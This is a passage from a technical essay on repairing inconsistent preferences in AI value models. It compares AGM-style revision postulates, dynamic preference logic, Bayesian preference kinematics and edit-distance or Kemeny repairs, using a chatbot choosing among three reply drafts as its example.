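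Suppose the prior order is F, G, S and the new preference is S over F, with N left out. The trivial ranking puts F over G and G over S on the same level. Adding both would create a cycle, so the method adds neither. Only S over F remains, and Gentle is unranked. The chatbot can rule out Frank but has no basis for choosing between Short and Gentle. Under the lexicographic ranking, the method adds F over G and then has to skip G over S. The result is S, F, G, and the chatbot sends Short. The opposite ranking would produce G, S, F, and the chatbot would send Gentle.

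The vote counts would support the lexicographic ranking here, since F over G has a larger majority than G over S. But the method also keeps S over F, which has the smallest majority of the three. The reason for keeping it must be something other than the counts, such as the user having thought about that preference longer.

The trivial ranking can also discard a comparison that does not conflict with the input. Suppose the user says that Short is better than both Frank and Gentle. This contradicts G over S but not F over G, since the order S, F, G satisfies both the input and F over G. The method counts F over G as part of a cycle anyway, because the prior still contains G over S when the method looks for cycles. Both comparisons are on the same level, so the method removes both and leaves Frank and Gentle unranked. Partial meet contraction on a belief base would keep F over G even if all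 comparisons were equally entrenched. A strict ranking, one without ties, also avoids the loss because the method then tries each comparison separately.

A strict ranking of the comparisons can still lead to large changes in a long order. Suppose the prior ranks 100 replies and the user says that the last is better than the first. All 99 direct comparisons between neighboring replies now lie on one cycle, and the method removes only the lowest-ranked of them. If it removes the comparison between replies 99 and 100, reply 100 moves to the top and 99 pairs of replies change places. If it removes the one between replies 50 and 51, the bottom half moves above the top half, which reverses 2,500 of the 4,950 pairs. Both results remove only one direct comparison, so what counts as "no more than necessary" depends heavily on what one measures. Methods that minimize the number of reversed pairs would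 never produce the second result.

### Four postulates for revising an order

Haret and Wallner also state four postulates that mention no procedure. They correspond to AGM postulates for revision:

| Postulate | In symbols | In words | AGM counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | π ▷ o = (o ∪ δ)⁺ for some set δ of direct comparisons of π, and contains no cycle | The result consists of the new preference, some direct comparisons from the prior, and what follows from them | Closure, Success, Inclusion and Consistency |
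| P2 | α ⊆ π ▷ o | The result keeps the cycle-free part | Vacuity |
| P3 | π ▷ (o₁ ∪ o₂)⁺ ⊆ ((π ▷ o₁) ∪ o₂)⁺ | Revising by two inputs together yields nothing beyond revising by o₁ and then adding o₂ | Superexpansion |
| P4 | If ((π ▷ o₁) ∪ o₂)⁺ contains no cycle, it is a subset of π ▷ (o₁ ∪ o₂)⁺ | If o₂ fits with the result of revising by o₁, revising by both together loses nothing | Subexpansion |

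Superexpansion and Subexpansion are the supplementary AGM postulates for revision. They make an agent's choices consistent from one revision to the next, as the two extra postulates about conjunctions do for contraction. Extensionality has no counterpart in the table because the inputs here are sets of comparisons instead of sentences, and two wordings of the same comparisons are the same set.

P1 is stronger than the four AGM postulates it replaces. If the user has said only that S is better than F, a result could rank S over both F and G but leave F and G unranked. This result accepts the new preference, contains no cycle, and stays within what follows from the prior and the input combined. P1 excludes it because nobody has stated S over G, and S over G does not follow from the comparisons that the result keeps. In the order S, F, G, by contrast, S over G follows from S over F and F over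 G.

A repair can reverse a comparison as well as remove it, but P1 allows a repair to reverse G over S only if comparisons that the system still accepts imply S over G.

P1 also excludes the order S, G, F, because that order would have to take S over G or G over F from one of the sources, and neither source contains either as a direct comparison. If the user did change their mind about all three replies at once, they would have to tell the system.

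### The ranking behind the choices

Every ranking of the direct comparisons yields a revision operator that satisfies the four postulates, with one restriction on P3 and P4 that the next subsection explains. Under the same restriction, Haret and Wallner prove the converse, that any operator that satisfies P1 to P4 gives the same results as their procedure would under some ranking. This holds even if the operator is a neural network or a committee that contains no explicit ranking.

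An observer can recover the ranking by forcing the operator to choose between comparisons. To test whether F over G matters more than S over N in the order F, G, S, N, the observer revises by the pair of preferences G over S and N over F. These form a cycle with F over G and S over N, so the operator must give up at least one of the two comparisons under test. If it drops only S over N, then F over G ranks at least as high. If it drops both, they tie. For neighbouring comparisons such as F over G and G over S, the observer needs only one input, S over F. The correction to the three replies is an input of this kind, which makes it the smallest test of the ranking.

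These test results form a usable ranking only if they are transitive, which is the hardest part to prove. Suppose the tests rank comparison a at least as high as b, and b at least as high as c. Haret and Wallner construct an input that contains everything needed for a ring except a, b and c, so at least one of the three must be left out. They show, case by case, that P3 and P4 require leaving out c. Adding b to the input leaves only a and c to choose between, and c is still left out, so a ranks at least as high as c. An operator with circular priorities would therefore violate P3 or P4.

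The theorem gives a developer a way to audit a repair script that nobody fully understands. An order of 100 replies has 99 direct comparisons, which form 4,851 pairs. Because the ranking of these comparisons is transitive, a standard sorting method can recover it in fewer than 600 tests. The developer can then ask whether anyone would defend that ranking. Neither the theorem nor the audit shows whether it matches what the person cares about most. Haret and Wallner aim to ensure that "whatever the choice is, it is made in a coherent way".

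The assumption behind the direct comparisons is weaker than it looks here, because neighbours in a finished ranking are not always pairs that a labeller judged. A labeller may have compared Frank with Short directly and never seen Gentle beside Short. The method would then protect the inferred order of Gentle and Short and discard the labeller's judgement of Frank and Short. Haret and Wallner leave rankings of all comparisons, and priors with gaps, to future work.

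### Where transitivity gets in the way

P3 and P4 require that adding a second input not disturb the choices an operator made for the first, but in preference orders it sometimes must. Haret and Wallner show this with a four-item example, which also works with F, G, S, N as the prior. Suppose the comparison F over G ranks highest, then G over S, then S over N.

Let o₁ be N over F, perhaps because a reviewer has decided that Frank does more harm than silence. This forms a cycle with the three direct comparisons. The method adds F over G, then G over S, but skips S over N because it would complete the cycle. The resulting order is N, F, G, S.

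Now let o₂ be S over F, and suppose we revise the original prior by both inputs at once. The method again adds F over G. It skips G over S, which would now form a cycle with S over F and F over G. Without G over S, nothing blocks S over N, so the method adds it. The result is S, N, F, G, which keeps the lowest-ranked comparison, S over N, but not the middle one, G over S.

This violates P3. The combined revision ranks S over N, but revising by o₁ and then adding o₂ does not, because N is above everything else after the first step and adding S over F leaves it there. P4 does not apply here, because adding S over F to the order N, F, G, S creates a cycle.

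Transitivity causes the problem. Neither input mentions F over G or G over S, and each comparison on its own is consistent with both inputs. Together, though, they imply F over S, which contradicts o₂. Haret and Wallner call two inputs coordinated when this does not happen. The precise condition concerns sets of direct comparisons that lie on a cycle with o₁, where o₁ and o₂ together imply neither the comparisons nor their opposites. If o₁ and o₂ are coordinated, every such set that is consistent with o₁ is also consistent with o₁ and o₂ together. The set {F over G, G over S} is consistent with N over F but not with both inputs, so the inputs in the example are not coordinated.

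They prove that the procedure satisfies P3 and P4, whatever the ranking, if and only if the inputs are coordinated. They see no fault in P3 or in uncoordinated inputs, and conclude that the postulates should be limited to cases where the ranking can work as intended. That seems right, because once G over S has been removed, the inputs give no reason to reject S over N, and dropping it merely to satisfy P3 would be a pointless loss. With three options, any two compatible inputs are coordinated. The guarantee covers fewer cases in long orders, where one input can complete a cycle of many comparisons and another can compare two options that are not adjacent in that cycle.

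*An Axiomatic Approach to Revising Preferences*, a follow-up by Haret and Wallner, avoids the coordination condition by using a weaker axiom. It requires the result to be a complete order, because a streaming service has to show its films in a single line, and it requires the ranking of comparisons to be strict. One axiom replaces P3 and P4, and it applies only if the second input is consistent with the result of the first revision. In the example, S over F contradicts N, F, G, S, so the axiom does not apply. Haret and Wallner prove a matching representation theorem without the coordination condition. The result also has the same format as the prior, which repeated revision requires and the 2021 method could not guarantee when comparisons tied, but the developer must decide every tie in advance.

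### How hard the computation is

Alechina, Liu and Logan (2013), in *Minimal preference change*, approach the same problem without a ranking. They want to quickly compute the contraction that removes the fewest preferences. Their preference set is closed, so it contains the inferred comparisons along with the stated ones. To remove "F is better than S" from the order F, G, S, the agent must delete that preference and also either F over G or G over S, because those two together imply it. In general, the number of deletions is one more than the number of options between the two being compared, so it is 99 for the first and last of 100 replies.

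Their algorithm finds such a contraction in time proportional to the number of options. Revision then follows from the Levi identity. On the three replies with the input S over F, the algorithm deletes F over S and G over S, which leaves F over G and leads to S, F, G. Deleting F over G instead of G over S would have removed just as many comparisons, but the algorithm always deletes the ones involving the worse option, here S. It therefore does give some comparisons priority after all, though its designers chose that priority for convenience and not because anyone's values supported it.

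The speed also depends on a weak logic. In the extended version, Alechina and colleagues explain that they leave out the rule that if A and B are equally good and C is better than A, then C is better than B. They have no efficient algorithm for sets closed under that rule. They also give a reason to doubt it. Someone might find ice cream and sorbet equally nice, and prefer fruit salad to ice cream on health grounds, without having any view about how healthy sorbet is.

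Contracting by several preferences at once is much harder. Suppose the agent with the order F, G, S wants to give up both F over S and F over G. If it contracts by F over S first, the algorithm deletes F over S and G over S. Contracting by F over G then deletes the last remaining preference. But the agent could have kept G over S by deleting only F over S and F over G. To find the smallest contraction, it has to look ahead, and the number of possibilities can grow exponentially.

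The extended version proves that the problem is NP-hard, so no algorithm solves every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. The proof translates a known hard problem about networks, that of cutting the fewest links needed to disconnect certain pairs of points. It uses only judgements that two options are equally good, so the problem is hard even when restricted to such judgements. If the unwanted preferences fall into separate groups with no options in common, and each group has a suitably simple form such as a single ranking, the agent can deal with the groups one by one in polynomial time.

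Processing a single correction from a user therefore takes little compute, but changing a principle that bears on hundreds of linked comparisons may take a lot. Merging the preferences of several people raises the same difficulty. Alechina and colleagues give only an exponential-time search for the smallest change that makes the merged preferences consistent. As a faster substitute, they suggest keeping only the preferences that everybody shares, but the three groups of labellers in the Condorcet paradox share none, so this method would discard all their preferences.

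A ranking of comparisons removes much of this computational burden, but it shifts the hard part of the work to whoever supplies the ranking. Haret and Wallner's procedure tries each level of the ranking once and never revisits it, so it needs at most one check for cycles per direct comparison. This is possible because the procedure doesn't look for the smallest possible loss.

### What to do when the model is already inconsistent

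All these methods start from a consistent set of preferences, which a value model with a preference cycle lacks. The cycle of Frank, Gentle and Short cannot serve as Haret and Wallner's prior, which must be a ranking. It cannot serve as the new preference either, because the 2021 method does not accept cyclic inputs, and under the axioms of Haret and Wallner's follow-up, an inconsistent input leaves the prior unchanged.

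A developer who wants to use the method must first divide the comparisons into a trusted part, which plays the role of the new preference, and a contestable part, which plays the role of the prior. For the three replies there are three ways to trust a single comparison:

| Trusted comparison | Prior formed by the other two | Possible results with a strict ranking |
|---|---|---|
| S over F | F, G, S | S, F, G or G, S, F |
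| F over G | G, S, F | F, G, S or S, F, G |
| G over S | S, F, G | G, S, F or F, G, S |

Each division excludes the order that drops the trusted comparison, and the ranking then determines which of the other two to choose. If the developer trusts two comparisons, those two fix the whole order, so no ranking is needed.

Logic does little to narrow the choice of which comparisons to trust. Any preference graph can be split into two parts without cycles by putting the options in an arbitrary order and separating the arrows that follow it from the arrows that run against it, and either part could be the trusted one. The method also requires the contestable part to be a single, complete ranking, which real comparison data rarely form. For a cycle that is already in the data, consolidation is more direct, because it takes all the comparisons together and needs only the entrenchment ordering. The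 revision method is more useful afterwards, when the model is consistent and a correction arrives.

The choice of what to trust also matters in richer models. *Preference revision and Bayesian updating* (2026) develops a theory of minimal change in which an agent holds its more trusted preferences fixed and revises the rest. An agent that learns an event has occurred might hold fixed its earlier preferences conditional on that event and its preferences among certain outcomes. The result then matches Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities on new evidence. If the agent instead holds fixed some of its unconditional preferences, the result can differ.

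Haret and Wallner motivate their own division with cases in which a person has already made it, such as when a moral commitment is meant to override an inclination. The judge who wishes that reading time did not affect the choice is such a person, and would place S over F in the contestable part. Trusting the other two comparisons restores the order F, G, S, so the chatbot sends Frank.

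## Dynamic preference logic and Bayesian accounts of preference change

The methods so far change a value model one comparison at a time. But people also change their preferences when they accept a general principle such as "keep it short", when they learn a fact, or when they come to care more about some outcome. Logicians and decision theorists have theories for each of these kinds of change. These inputs carry more information than a single comparison, sometimes enough to settle which older preference should go without a ranking of comparisons. However, all of these theories assume that the preferences were consistent to begin with.

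### Suggestions and radical upgrades

*Dynamic logic of preference upgrade* (van Benthem and Liu, 2007) represents preferences as an ordering of possible worlds, which are complete ways things could turn out. For the chatbot, one world per reply is enough. The relation "at least as good as", written ≥, must be transitive, and every world must be at least as good as itself, but two worlds may be unranked relative to each other.

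A principle φ, such as "the reply fits in two lines", is true in some worlds and false in others. Accepting it can change the ordering in two ways:

- A suggestion, written ♯φ, deletes a ≥ b whenever φ is false at a and true at b. It leaves everything else alone.
- A radical upgrade, written ⇑φ, places every world where φ is true above every world where it is false. Within each group it keeps the old order.

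Suppose the chatbot has a fourth draft, Both (B), which reassures the patient in two lines. The person likes Frank best, ranks Gentle and Short equal, and puts Both last because it sounds glib. A colleague then advises keeping replies short, which favours Short and Both.

| Pair | Before | After the suggestion | After the radical upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank, Short | F over S | Unranked | S over F |
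| Frank, Both | F over B | Unranked | B over F |
| Gentle, Both | G over B | Unranked | B over G |
| Gentle, Short | Equal | S over G | S over G |
| Frank, Gentle | F over G | F over G | F over G |
| Short, Both | S over B | S over B | S over B |

The suggestion breaks the tie in favour of Short, but where the person strictly preferred a long reply, it only cancels that preference. The chatbot can rule out Gentle and Both but has no basis for choosing between Frank and Short. The radical upgrade works like a command and gives the full order Short, Both, Frank, Gentle.

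Neither operation needs an entrenchment ordering, because the principle determines what to change. But when the input is a single comparison, the developer has to choose a principle to express it. Suppose the old order is F, G, S and the user reports preferring S to F. A radical upgrade by "the reply is Short" gives S, F, G, while one by "the reply is not Frank" gives G, S, F.

Conflicting principles don't produce a contradiction in dynamic preference logic. If one colleague suggests short replies and another suggests long ones, together they delete every preference link between short and long replies. With radical upgrades, the latest instruction takes precedence, whereas a script that skips later instructions favors the earlier ones. Van Benthem and Liu note that people often resolve such conflicts by ranking the issuers by authority, but they leave that ranking outside their logic.

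They also prove that the logic is complete and decidable. Its rules translate any statement about preferences after a suggestion into a statement about preferences before it. When φ is suggested, a link from one world to another at least as good survives exactly when φ is false at the first or true at the second, and the central rule reflects this. A developer could therefore work out what "keep it short" would do to a value model before applying the suggestion.

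### Which operations preserve transitivity

A suggestion never makes a transitive ordering intransitive. Suppose a ≥ b and b ≥ c still hold after the suggestion, but it has deleted a ≥ c. Then a is long and c is short. If b is short, the suggestion must also have deleted a ≥ b, and if b is long, it must have deleted b ≥ c. Both cases contradict the assumption. A radical upgrade also preserves transitivity. It keeps the old order within each group, so chains within a group remain transitive. A chain that crosses between groups must start with a short reply and end with a long one, and the upgrade ranks every short reply above every long one.

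A third operation that van Benthem and Liu mention can make a consistent ordering contradictory. It adds links so that every short reply is at least as good as every long one, but it doesn't delete any. In the example, Both becomes at least as good as Frank, and Frank is still at least as good as Short, but Short is still strictly better than Both.

Some logicians regard such losses as a defect of the approach. *For Better or for Worse* (van Benthem 2008) instead treats them as evidence that the constraints on preference are fragile, and transitivity has drawn criticism for decades. A developer who needs one consistent ranking cannot take that view and should use only the operations that preserve transitivity. Those operations are not shown to restore transitivity where it is missing, since both proofs start from an ordering that is already transitive.

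### Rankings derived from a list of priorities

People usually have reasons for ranking one reply above another, and a revision can change those reasons. Van Benthem describes a method by de Jongh and Liu that begins with a list of properties in order of importance. Two options are compared by the first property on the list that only one of them has, and the option that has it is better.

The cycle among the three replies could easily have arisen because a different property decided each pair. Suppose only Frank is candid, only Gentle is warm and only Short is brief.

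| List of priorities | Resulting order |
|---|---|
| Candour, warmth, brevity | F, G, S |
| Warmth, brevity, candour | G, S, F |
| Brevity, candour, warmth | S, F, G |

These are the three orders that consolidation allows. The other three ways of arranging the list each drop two of the person's comparisons instead of one. So the person can choose which comparison to drop by deciding which property matters most. People may find that easier, and the decision also covers replies that nobody has compared yet.

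Revision then means reordering the list, dropping a property, or adding a new one. Adding a property at the top has the same effect as a radical upgrade. Van Benthem and Liu's *Deontic Logic and Preference Change* also allows lists in which some properties have no rank relative to others. Adding a property to such a list without ranking it against the others has the effect of a suggestion. These lists generate exactly the reflexive and transitive orderings, so none can generate the ring.

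A ranked list can hold rules that seem to clash. Van Benthem and Liu consider a legal system that forbids murder but requires anyone who does commit murder to do it gently. They put "no murder" first and "no murder, or else a gentle one" second. This sorts the possible worlds into three tiers, and the second rule still gives guidance after someone has broken the first.

The list also contains information that the ranking lacks. The order Frank, Gentle, Short follows from the list "candour, warmth, brevity", but also from the list "candour, not brief". If the person stops caring about candour, the first list gives Gentle, Short, Frank, while the second leaves Frank and Gentle tied above Short. A value model that stored only the ranking would lack the information to determine which result to produce.

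### Preferences that change because beliefs change

Someone wants to eat the sushi on a plate, learns that the fish is old, and no longer wants to. Lang and van der Torre, in *From Belief Change to Preference Change*, argue that this person's ranking of worlds can stay the same, with eating fresh fish best, not eating second, and eating old fish worst.

The change is in how plausible those worlds are. Under one of the definitions considered, a person prefers eating to not eating if the most plausible world in which they eat is better than the most plausible world in which they don't. At first, the person compares eating fresh fish with not eating. Afterwards, they compare eating old fish with not eating, so their preference flips.

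If the data recorded only "eat" on one occasion and "don't eat" on another, they would show a direct reversal. Lang and van der Torre point out that the diagnosis depends on the model's language. If that language can describe eating but not freshness, the same episode looks like a change in the ranking of worlds. Comparison data for language models typically have this gap, because they record which reply the judge chose but not what the judge believed about the patient.

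Some contradictions therefore disappear once somebody corrects a factual error. Suppose the person prefers Short to Frank only because they think frightened patients stop reading after a few lines. If patients read to the end, the person may come to prefer Frank. This gives the order F, G, S without ranking the comparisons. A developer who had consolidated first, with S over F as the most entrenched comparison, would have kept the one judgement that rested on a mistake. It makes sense to check the facts behind a cycle before giving up any comparison. The check won't help where a preference changes with no new information, as when someone tires of a favourite mustard.

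Lang and van der Torre construct a case in which learning something already believed reverses a preference, so it is not enough to ask whether the information surprised the person. In an example with the same structure, an organiser expects a meeting to go well because she will be there. From best to worst, she ranks the possible outcomes as missing a good meeting, attending a good one, missing a bad one and attending a bad one. She prefers to attend, since she thinks the meeting would go badly without her. She then learns that it will go well whether or not she attends, and now she prefers to stay away, although she had believed all along that it would go well.

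A better test is whether the person expected the fact under both options. Lang and van der Torre prove that such a fact does not change the preference, given modest conditions on how beliefs change. They give sufficient conditions for eight such properties. They do not prove a representation theorem like Haret and Wallner's, so we cannot infer someone's belief revision rule from how their preferences respond to news.

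### Bradley's preference kinematics

Beliefs and desires also come in degrees. The philosopher Richard Bradley's Bayesian model, which Grüne-Yanoff compares with Hansson's, gives every proposition X a probability p(X) and a desirability v(X). A proposition's desirability is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probability.

A change starts in a partition, a set of propositions A₁, …, Aₙ of which exactly one is true. Experience shifts the probability or desirability of these directly, and the model works out the consequences for everything else. It holds fixed the person's conditional preferences, meaning those they have on the supposition that a particular Aᵢ is true. With asterisks for the new values, the updating formula is:

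v\*(X) = Σᵢ [v(X and Aᵢ) + v\*(Aᵢ) − v(Aᵢ)] × p\*(Aᵢ | X)

If beliefs stay the same, this simplifies to:

v\*(X) = v(X) + Σᵢ [v\*(Aᵢ) − v(Aᵢ)] × p(Aᵢ | X)

When a person comes to value an outcome more, each option gains desirability in proportion to how likely it makes that outcome. For example, if the person comes to care more about patients reading to the end, the desirability of that outcome might rise by 2 while the desirability of patients stopping early stays the same.

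| Reply | Chance that the patient reads to the end | Desirability before | Desirability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 50% | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Gentle | 60% | 4.7 | 5.9 |
| Short | 90% | 4.5 | 6.3 |

The order changes from F, G, S to S, F, G, and Gentle's position depends on the probabilities. If Gentle had a 70% chance of holding the patient's attention, it would reach 6.1 and the order would be S, G, F, which reverses every old comparison. Haret and Wallner's first postulate excludes that order when the only input is S over F. The Bayesian model allows it because the change in what the person values gives a reason for each reversal.

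Bradley shows that the formula can represent any shift from one pair of probability and desirability functions to another, given a suitable partition. It therefore constrains a revision only after someone has specified where the change began.

### Grüne-Yanoff's criticisms and the Bayesian reply

When the input is only that the user now prefers S to F, the partition consists of the replies themselves. The formula then reduces to the tautology that each reply's new desirability equals itself. Three orderings of the replies fit the input, and nothing in the model selects one of them.

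Grüne-Yanoff makes four criticisms on this basis. One is that the model is unrealistic, because it starts with new desirabilities for a whole partition. A diner who changes their mind about two dishes on a familiar menu of 23 does not start with new scores for all 23. Another criticism is that, for the same reason, the model leaves out an important mechanism, how one reversal spreads to other preferences, which has to be worked out before the model can be applied.

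Grüne-Yanoff also objects that the model ignores information in the person's preferences, such as which pairs they have never compared. Suppose Ana and Ben both prefer F to G and G to S, but only Ben has compared F with S directly, and he prefers F. Both then come to prefer S to G, and later G to F. Ana's preferences are now S over G and G over F, which are consistent. Ben also still prefers F to S, so his preferences form a cycle and he must give up at least one of them. A desirability function ranks F above S for both from the start, so it cannot show that Ana has nothing to repair. Hansson's framework can, provided its rules forbid cycles without adding every comparison that transitivity implies.

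The last criticism is that adding a similarity measure to the Bayesian model can lead to misleading advice. One measure counts the options whose desirability changes. If the old order is F, G, S, N and the input is S over F, moving F to the bottom changes only one option's desirability, so it counts as one of the smallest revisions, although it reverses three comparisons. Another measure adds up the sizes of the changes. If the only options are F, G and S, equally spaced in that order, then S, G, F is no further from the old order than S, F, G by this measure, although it reverses one more comparison.

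The point about missing comparisons matters most for value models, because nobody judges every pair of replies. The objection to similarity measures is weaker. Bradley's theory contains none, and Grüne-Yanoff tests only two, one of them at Bradley's suggestion, with equally spaced desirabilities. The comparison also covers only changes that begin with a single preference and involve no change in belief. Grüne-Yanoff acknowledges that this restriction mainly disadvantages the Bayesian model.

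A Bayesian can reply that counting comparisons ignores how strong they are. Suppose the user barely prefers Frank to Gentle but strongly prefers Gentle to Short. If the user then reports preferring Short to Frank, giving up either earlier preference counts as an equal loss, though giving up the slight one seems a much smaller loss. Grüne-Yanoff concedes that the Bayesian model contains relevant information about degrees that the AGM model lacks. Van Benthem and Liu also say that many settings need finer distinctions of intensity, and they point to a numerical version of their logic in which instructions add or subtract points.

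An AGM theorist could use the same information by ranking strong preferences as more entrenched. But a weak preference can be firmly entrenched. A shopper may only slightly prefer the cheaper of two identical jars and still never give that preference up. Desirabilities can therefore help determine an entrenchment ordering but can't replace it.

### Starting from a contradiction

Bradley's model cannot represent the ring of Frank, Gentle and Short because, like a reward model, it gives each option a single number. His extension for incomplete attitudes uses a set of desirability functions, and one option is preferred to another only if every function ranks it higher. If the set contains one function for each consolidated order, each of the person's three comparisons holds in only two of the three functions. The person therefore has no preferences among the replies, which is also the result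 when consolidation treats the comparisons as equally entrenched.

Lang and van der Torre also require a complete, transitive ranking of worlds. In their account, preferences among three mutually exclusive replies never form a ring if the person's beliefs stay fixed. The account suggests that a ring could arise because those beliefs changed between comparisons. For example, the person may have pictured a calm patient when comparing Frank with Gentle and a panicking one when comparing Short with Frank. In that case the comparisons involve different situations, and the repair is to record the circumstances of each one.

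The operators of dynamic logic can be applied to a preference cycle, although the proofs about transitivity no longer hold. A radical upgrade by "fits in two lines" puts Short (S) first and keeps F above G, which gives the order S, F, G. The upgrade breaks every cycle that contains both short and long replies, because any such cycle ranks some long reply above a short one, and the upgrade removes all of those rankings. It does not break cycles that contain only long replies. It also reverses every other preference for a long reply over a short one, including those that contradicted nothing, so it can change far more than the repair requires.

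In AGM-style methods, the result depends heavily on whether the system draws inferences before or after the repair. Alechina and colleagues use a weak logic in which a contradiction does not imply every sentence, so a cycle does not affect comparisons among replies outside it. When an agent takes in several new preferences at once, they propose pooling the old and new ones, adding everything that follows, and then removing as few as possible to eliminate the contradictions. But everything that follows from the cycle includes each comparison in both directions, and a cycle running the opposite way would produce the same set. All six orders then count as equally small repairs, even S, G, F, which reverses two of the three comparisons the person made. If the system consolidates the stated comparisons first and draws inferences afterwards, the choice is limited to the three orders that reverse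 only one.

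## Repair by the smallest change: edit distance and least squares

AGM theory needs a ranking of the person's comparisons, while dynamic logic and the Bayesian model need a reason for the change. A developer who has neither can still choose the consistent order closest to what the person said, without deciding which values matter most. Each comparison records something the person told the system, so a repair should overturn as little as possible.

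Which repair is smallest depends on how the developer measures distance. Edit distance counts the comparisons that a repair changes. Least squares gives each option a score so that the differences between scores match the margins of victory as closely as possible. For the three replies, edit distance leaves a three-way tie, while least squares overturns two of the person's three verdicts.

### Edit distance

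A feedback arc set is a set of arrows whose removal leaves a graph without cycles. A minimum feedback arc set contains as few arrows as possible. In the ring of Frank, Gentle and Short, removing any one of the three arrows breaks the cycle.

In *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* (2023), the blogger niplav builds a repair method on this idea. The method adds and removes arrows in the preference graph until the graph is a complete ranking without ties. Each addition or removal counts as one edit, so reversing an arrow counts as two. The method returns every ranking that needs the fewest edits. For convenience, niplav defines consistency by the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the usual conditions for rational preference in economics, without endorsing them as the ideal of rationality. When the options involve no risk, only the transitivity and completeness axioms matter.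 Completeness makes a missing comparison a fault too, so the method fills it in.

niplav proves that the closest rankings are exactly those that result from removing a minimum feedback arc set and then putting the options in any order that respects the remaining arrows. A short count shows why. Suppose the graph has n options and e arrows, and a repair removes m of them. A complete ranking has n(n−1)/2 arrows, so the repair must add n(n−1)/2 − e + m. The total is:

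edits = m + (n(n−1)/2 − e + m) = 2m + n(n−1)/2 − e

Only m differs between repairs, so a repair with the fewest edits always has the fewest removals. niplav's *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones* leaves open whether adding a preference is a larger change than removing one, but the answer doesn't affect which rankings are closest. If each addition has weight a and each removal has weight r, the total is (a + r)m plus a constant, so the same rankings minimize it whatever the weights are.

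For the ring, m is 1 and the distance is two edits. Three rankings are at that distance: (F, G, S), (G, S, F) and (S, F, G). Consolidation allows the same three rankings, and edit distance does not favor any of them over the others.

### How many repairs can tie

If a graph has n options and no arrows, all n! rankings are equally close to it. A graph with arrows can also have many closest rankings. One of niplav's examples has seven options and seven arrows, five of which form a cycle, and 49 rankings tie for closest.

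niplav also generated every possible graph with up to five options, and random samples of graphs with six and seven. The average number of closest rankings was 2.6 for three options, 9.4 for five and 36 for seven. The share of graphs with a single closest ranking fell from 28% to 10% to 4%. These figures probably overstate the problem for a value model with few gaps, because most of the graphs lack some comparisons or contain arrows in both directions. If every pair of three options has exactly one arrow, the average is only 1.5.

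niplav suggests treating the tied rankings as voters and combining them with methods from social choice theory. This doesn't help with the three replies. Two of the three tied rankings put Frank above Gentle, two put Gentle above Short, and two put Short above Frank, so a majority vote reproduces the original ring.

### Dropping the weakest comparison

A better way to break the tie is to weight each arrow by its margin, the number of judgements for it minus the number against. The margins are 16 for F over G, 4 for G over S and 2 for S over F. The repair then removes the arrows with the smallest total margin, here S over F.

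*The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings* (Madarasi, 2026) gives the formula behind this. Any order contradicts at least as many judgements on each pair as there are in the minority, for a total of 2 + 8 + 9 = 19 in the example. Each majority that the order overturns adds its margin to that number. Minimising the total margin of the overturned majorities therefore minimises the number of contradicted judgements. When the judgements come from several people's rankings, this is Kemeny's rule, a standard method of combining them.

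| Order | Majority comparisons overturned | Judgements contradicted, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| F, G, S | S over F | 21 |
| S, F, G | G over S | 23 |
| F, S, G | G over S, S over F | 25 |
| G, S, F | F over G | 35 |
| G, F, S | F over G, S over F | 37 |
| S, G, F | F over G, G over S | 39 |

The chatbot would send Frank. The ranking F, S, G contradicts fewer judgements than G, S, F, even though it overturns two majorities instead of one, because neither of those majorities was large.

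### Why the smallest repair is hard to find

Finding the closest ranking is NP-hard. niplav shows this with Slater's problem, which is to find the ranking that reverses the fewest arrows in a graph with exactly one arrow between every two options. Slater's problem is NP-hard, and a fast method for edit distance would also solve it. *The Smoothed Complexity of Computing Kemeny and Slater Rankings* (2020) credits Alon (2006) and Conitzer (2006) with showing that finding minimum feedback arc sets in such graphs is hard.

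Madarasi proves that finding the smallest repair remains NP-hard even when the arrows are the majority verdicts of just three labellers, each with a complete ranking, and every pair splits two to one. Checking whether a proposed order is optimal is also hard, so a developer cannot quickly confirm that an approximate method has found the smallest repair. Finding only the best reply, which is all a chatbot needs, is hard too. Lampis (2021), in *Determining a Slater Winner is Complete for Parallel Access to NP*, shows that deciding whether a given option wins under Slater's rule is at least as hard as any problem in NP, even with seven voters, and Madarasi lowers that number to three. If more than two thirds of the panel agree on every pair, the majorities form a ranking and need no repair.

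Approximation is easier. According to *Tournament Ranking* (Song, Yang and Zang, 2026), a polynomial-time algorithm can come within any chosen percentage of the minimum if there is one arrow between every two options. But an order close to the minimum can still put a different reply first. The order S, F, G contradicts only two more judgements than F, G, S, yet the chatbot would send Short instead of Frank.

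This difficulty matters little for a handful of replies to one prompt, because a program can try every possible order, and four replies have only 24. It is serious for a value model that ranks hundreds of outcomes or principles together.

### Which consistent parts survive

Someone whose preferences about food are inconsistent overall may still have consistent preferences about fruit. It seems reasonable to ask that a repair leave the consistent preferences alone. niplav's version of this condition applies to groups of options whose comparisons are complete and consistent, but would not be if any other option were added. Each such group should keep its order in at least one of the closest rankings.

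Edit distance fails this test. niplav's counterexample has four options, which here can be the three replies and N, sending no reply. Suppose the person also prefers Gentle to no reply and no reply to Frank, but has never compared Short with no reply. Their preferences now form two rings, F over G over S over F and F over G over N over F. The only single arrow that breaks both is F over G, so the two closest rankings (G, S, N, F and G, N, S, F) both reverse the preference for Frank over Gentle.

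In niplav's random graphs with seven options, a consistent group survived in 93% of the closest rankings on average. In graphs with up to three options, at least one consistent group always survives. niplav conjectures that almost no consistent groups survive in very large graphs.

This failure extends beyond edit distance, since niplav proves that no method can pass the test with a manageable number of outputs. If k separate rings of three options are stacked so that everything in a higher ring beats everything in a lower one, choosing one arrow from each ring gives 3^k consistent groups. A single ranking can keep at most two arrows of each ring, so it preserves at most 2^k of these groups. Covering all of them takes at least 1.5^k rankings, which is 58 for ten rings. A method that returns one order, as AGM revision with a strict ranking does, must lose some of these groups.

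Edit distance does satisfy a condition about the graph as a whole. Suppose the options fall into two groups, and the person strictly prefers every option in the first to every option in the second. niplav calls the first group completely dominating and proves that every closest ranking keeps it on top. If a ranking didn't, some option from the lower group would stand directly above one from the upper group. Swapping the two would restore a comparison the person made and leave every other pair unchanged, so the ranking could not have been closest. For instance, if the person prefers all three replies to an insult, every closest ranking places the insult below all three, even though the preferences among the replies form a ring.

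### HodgeRank

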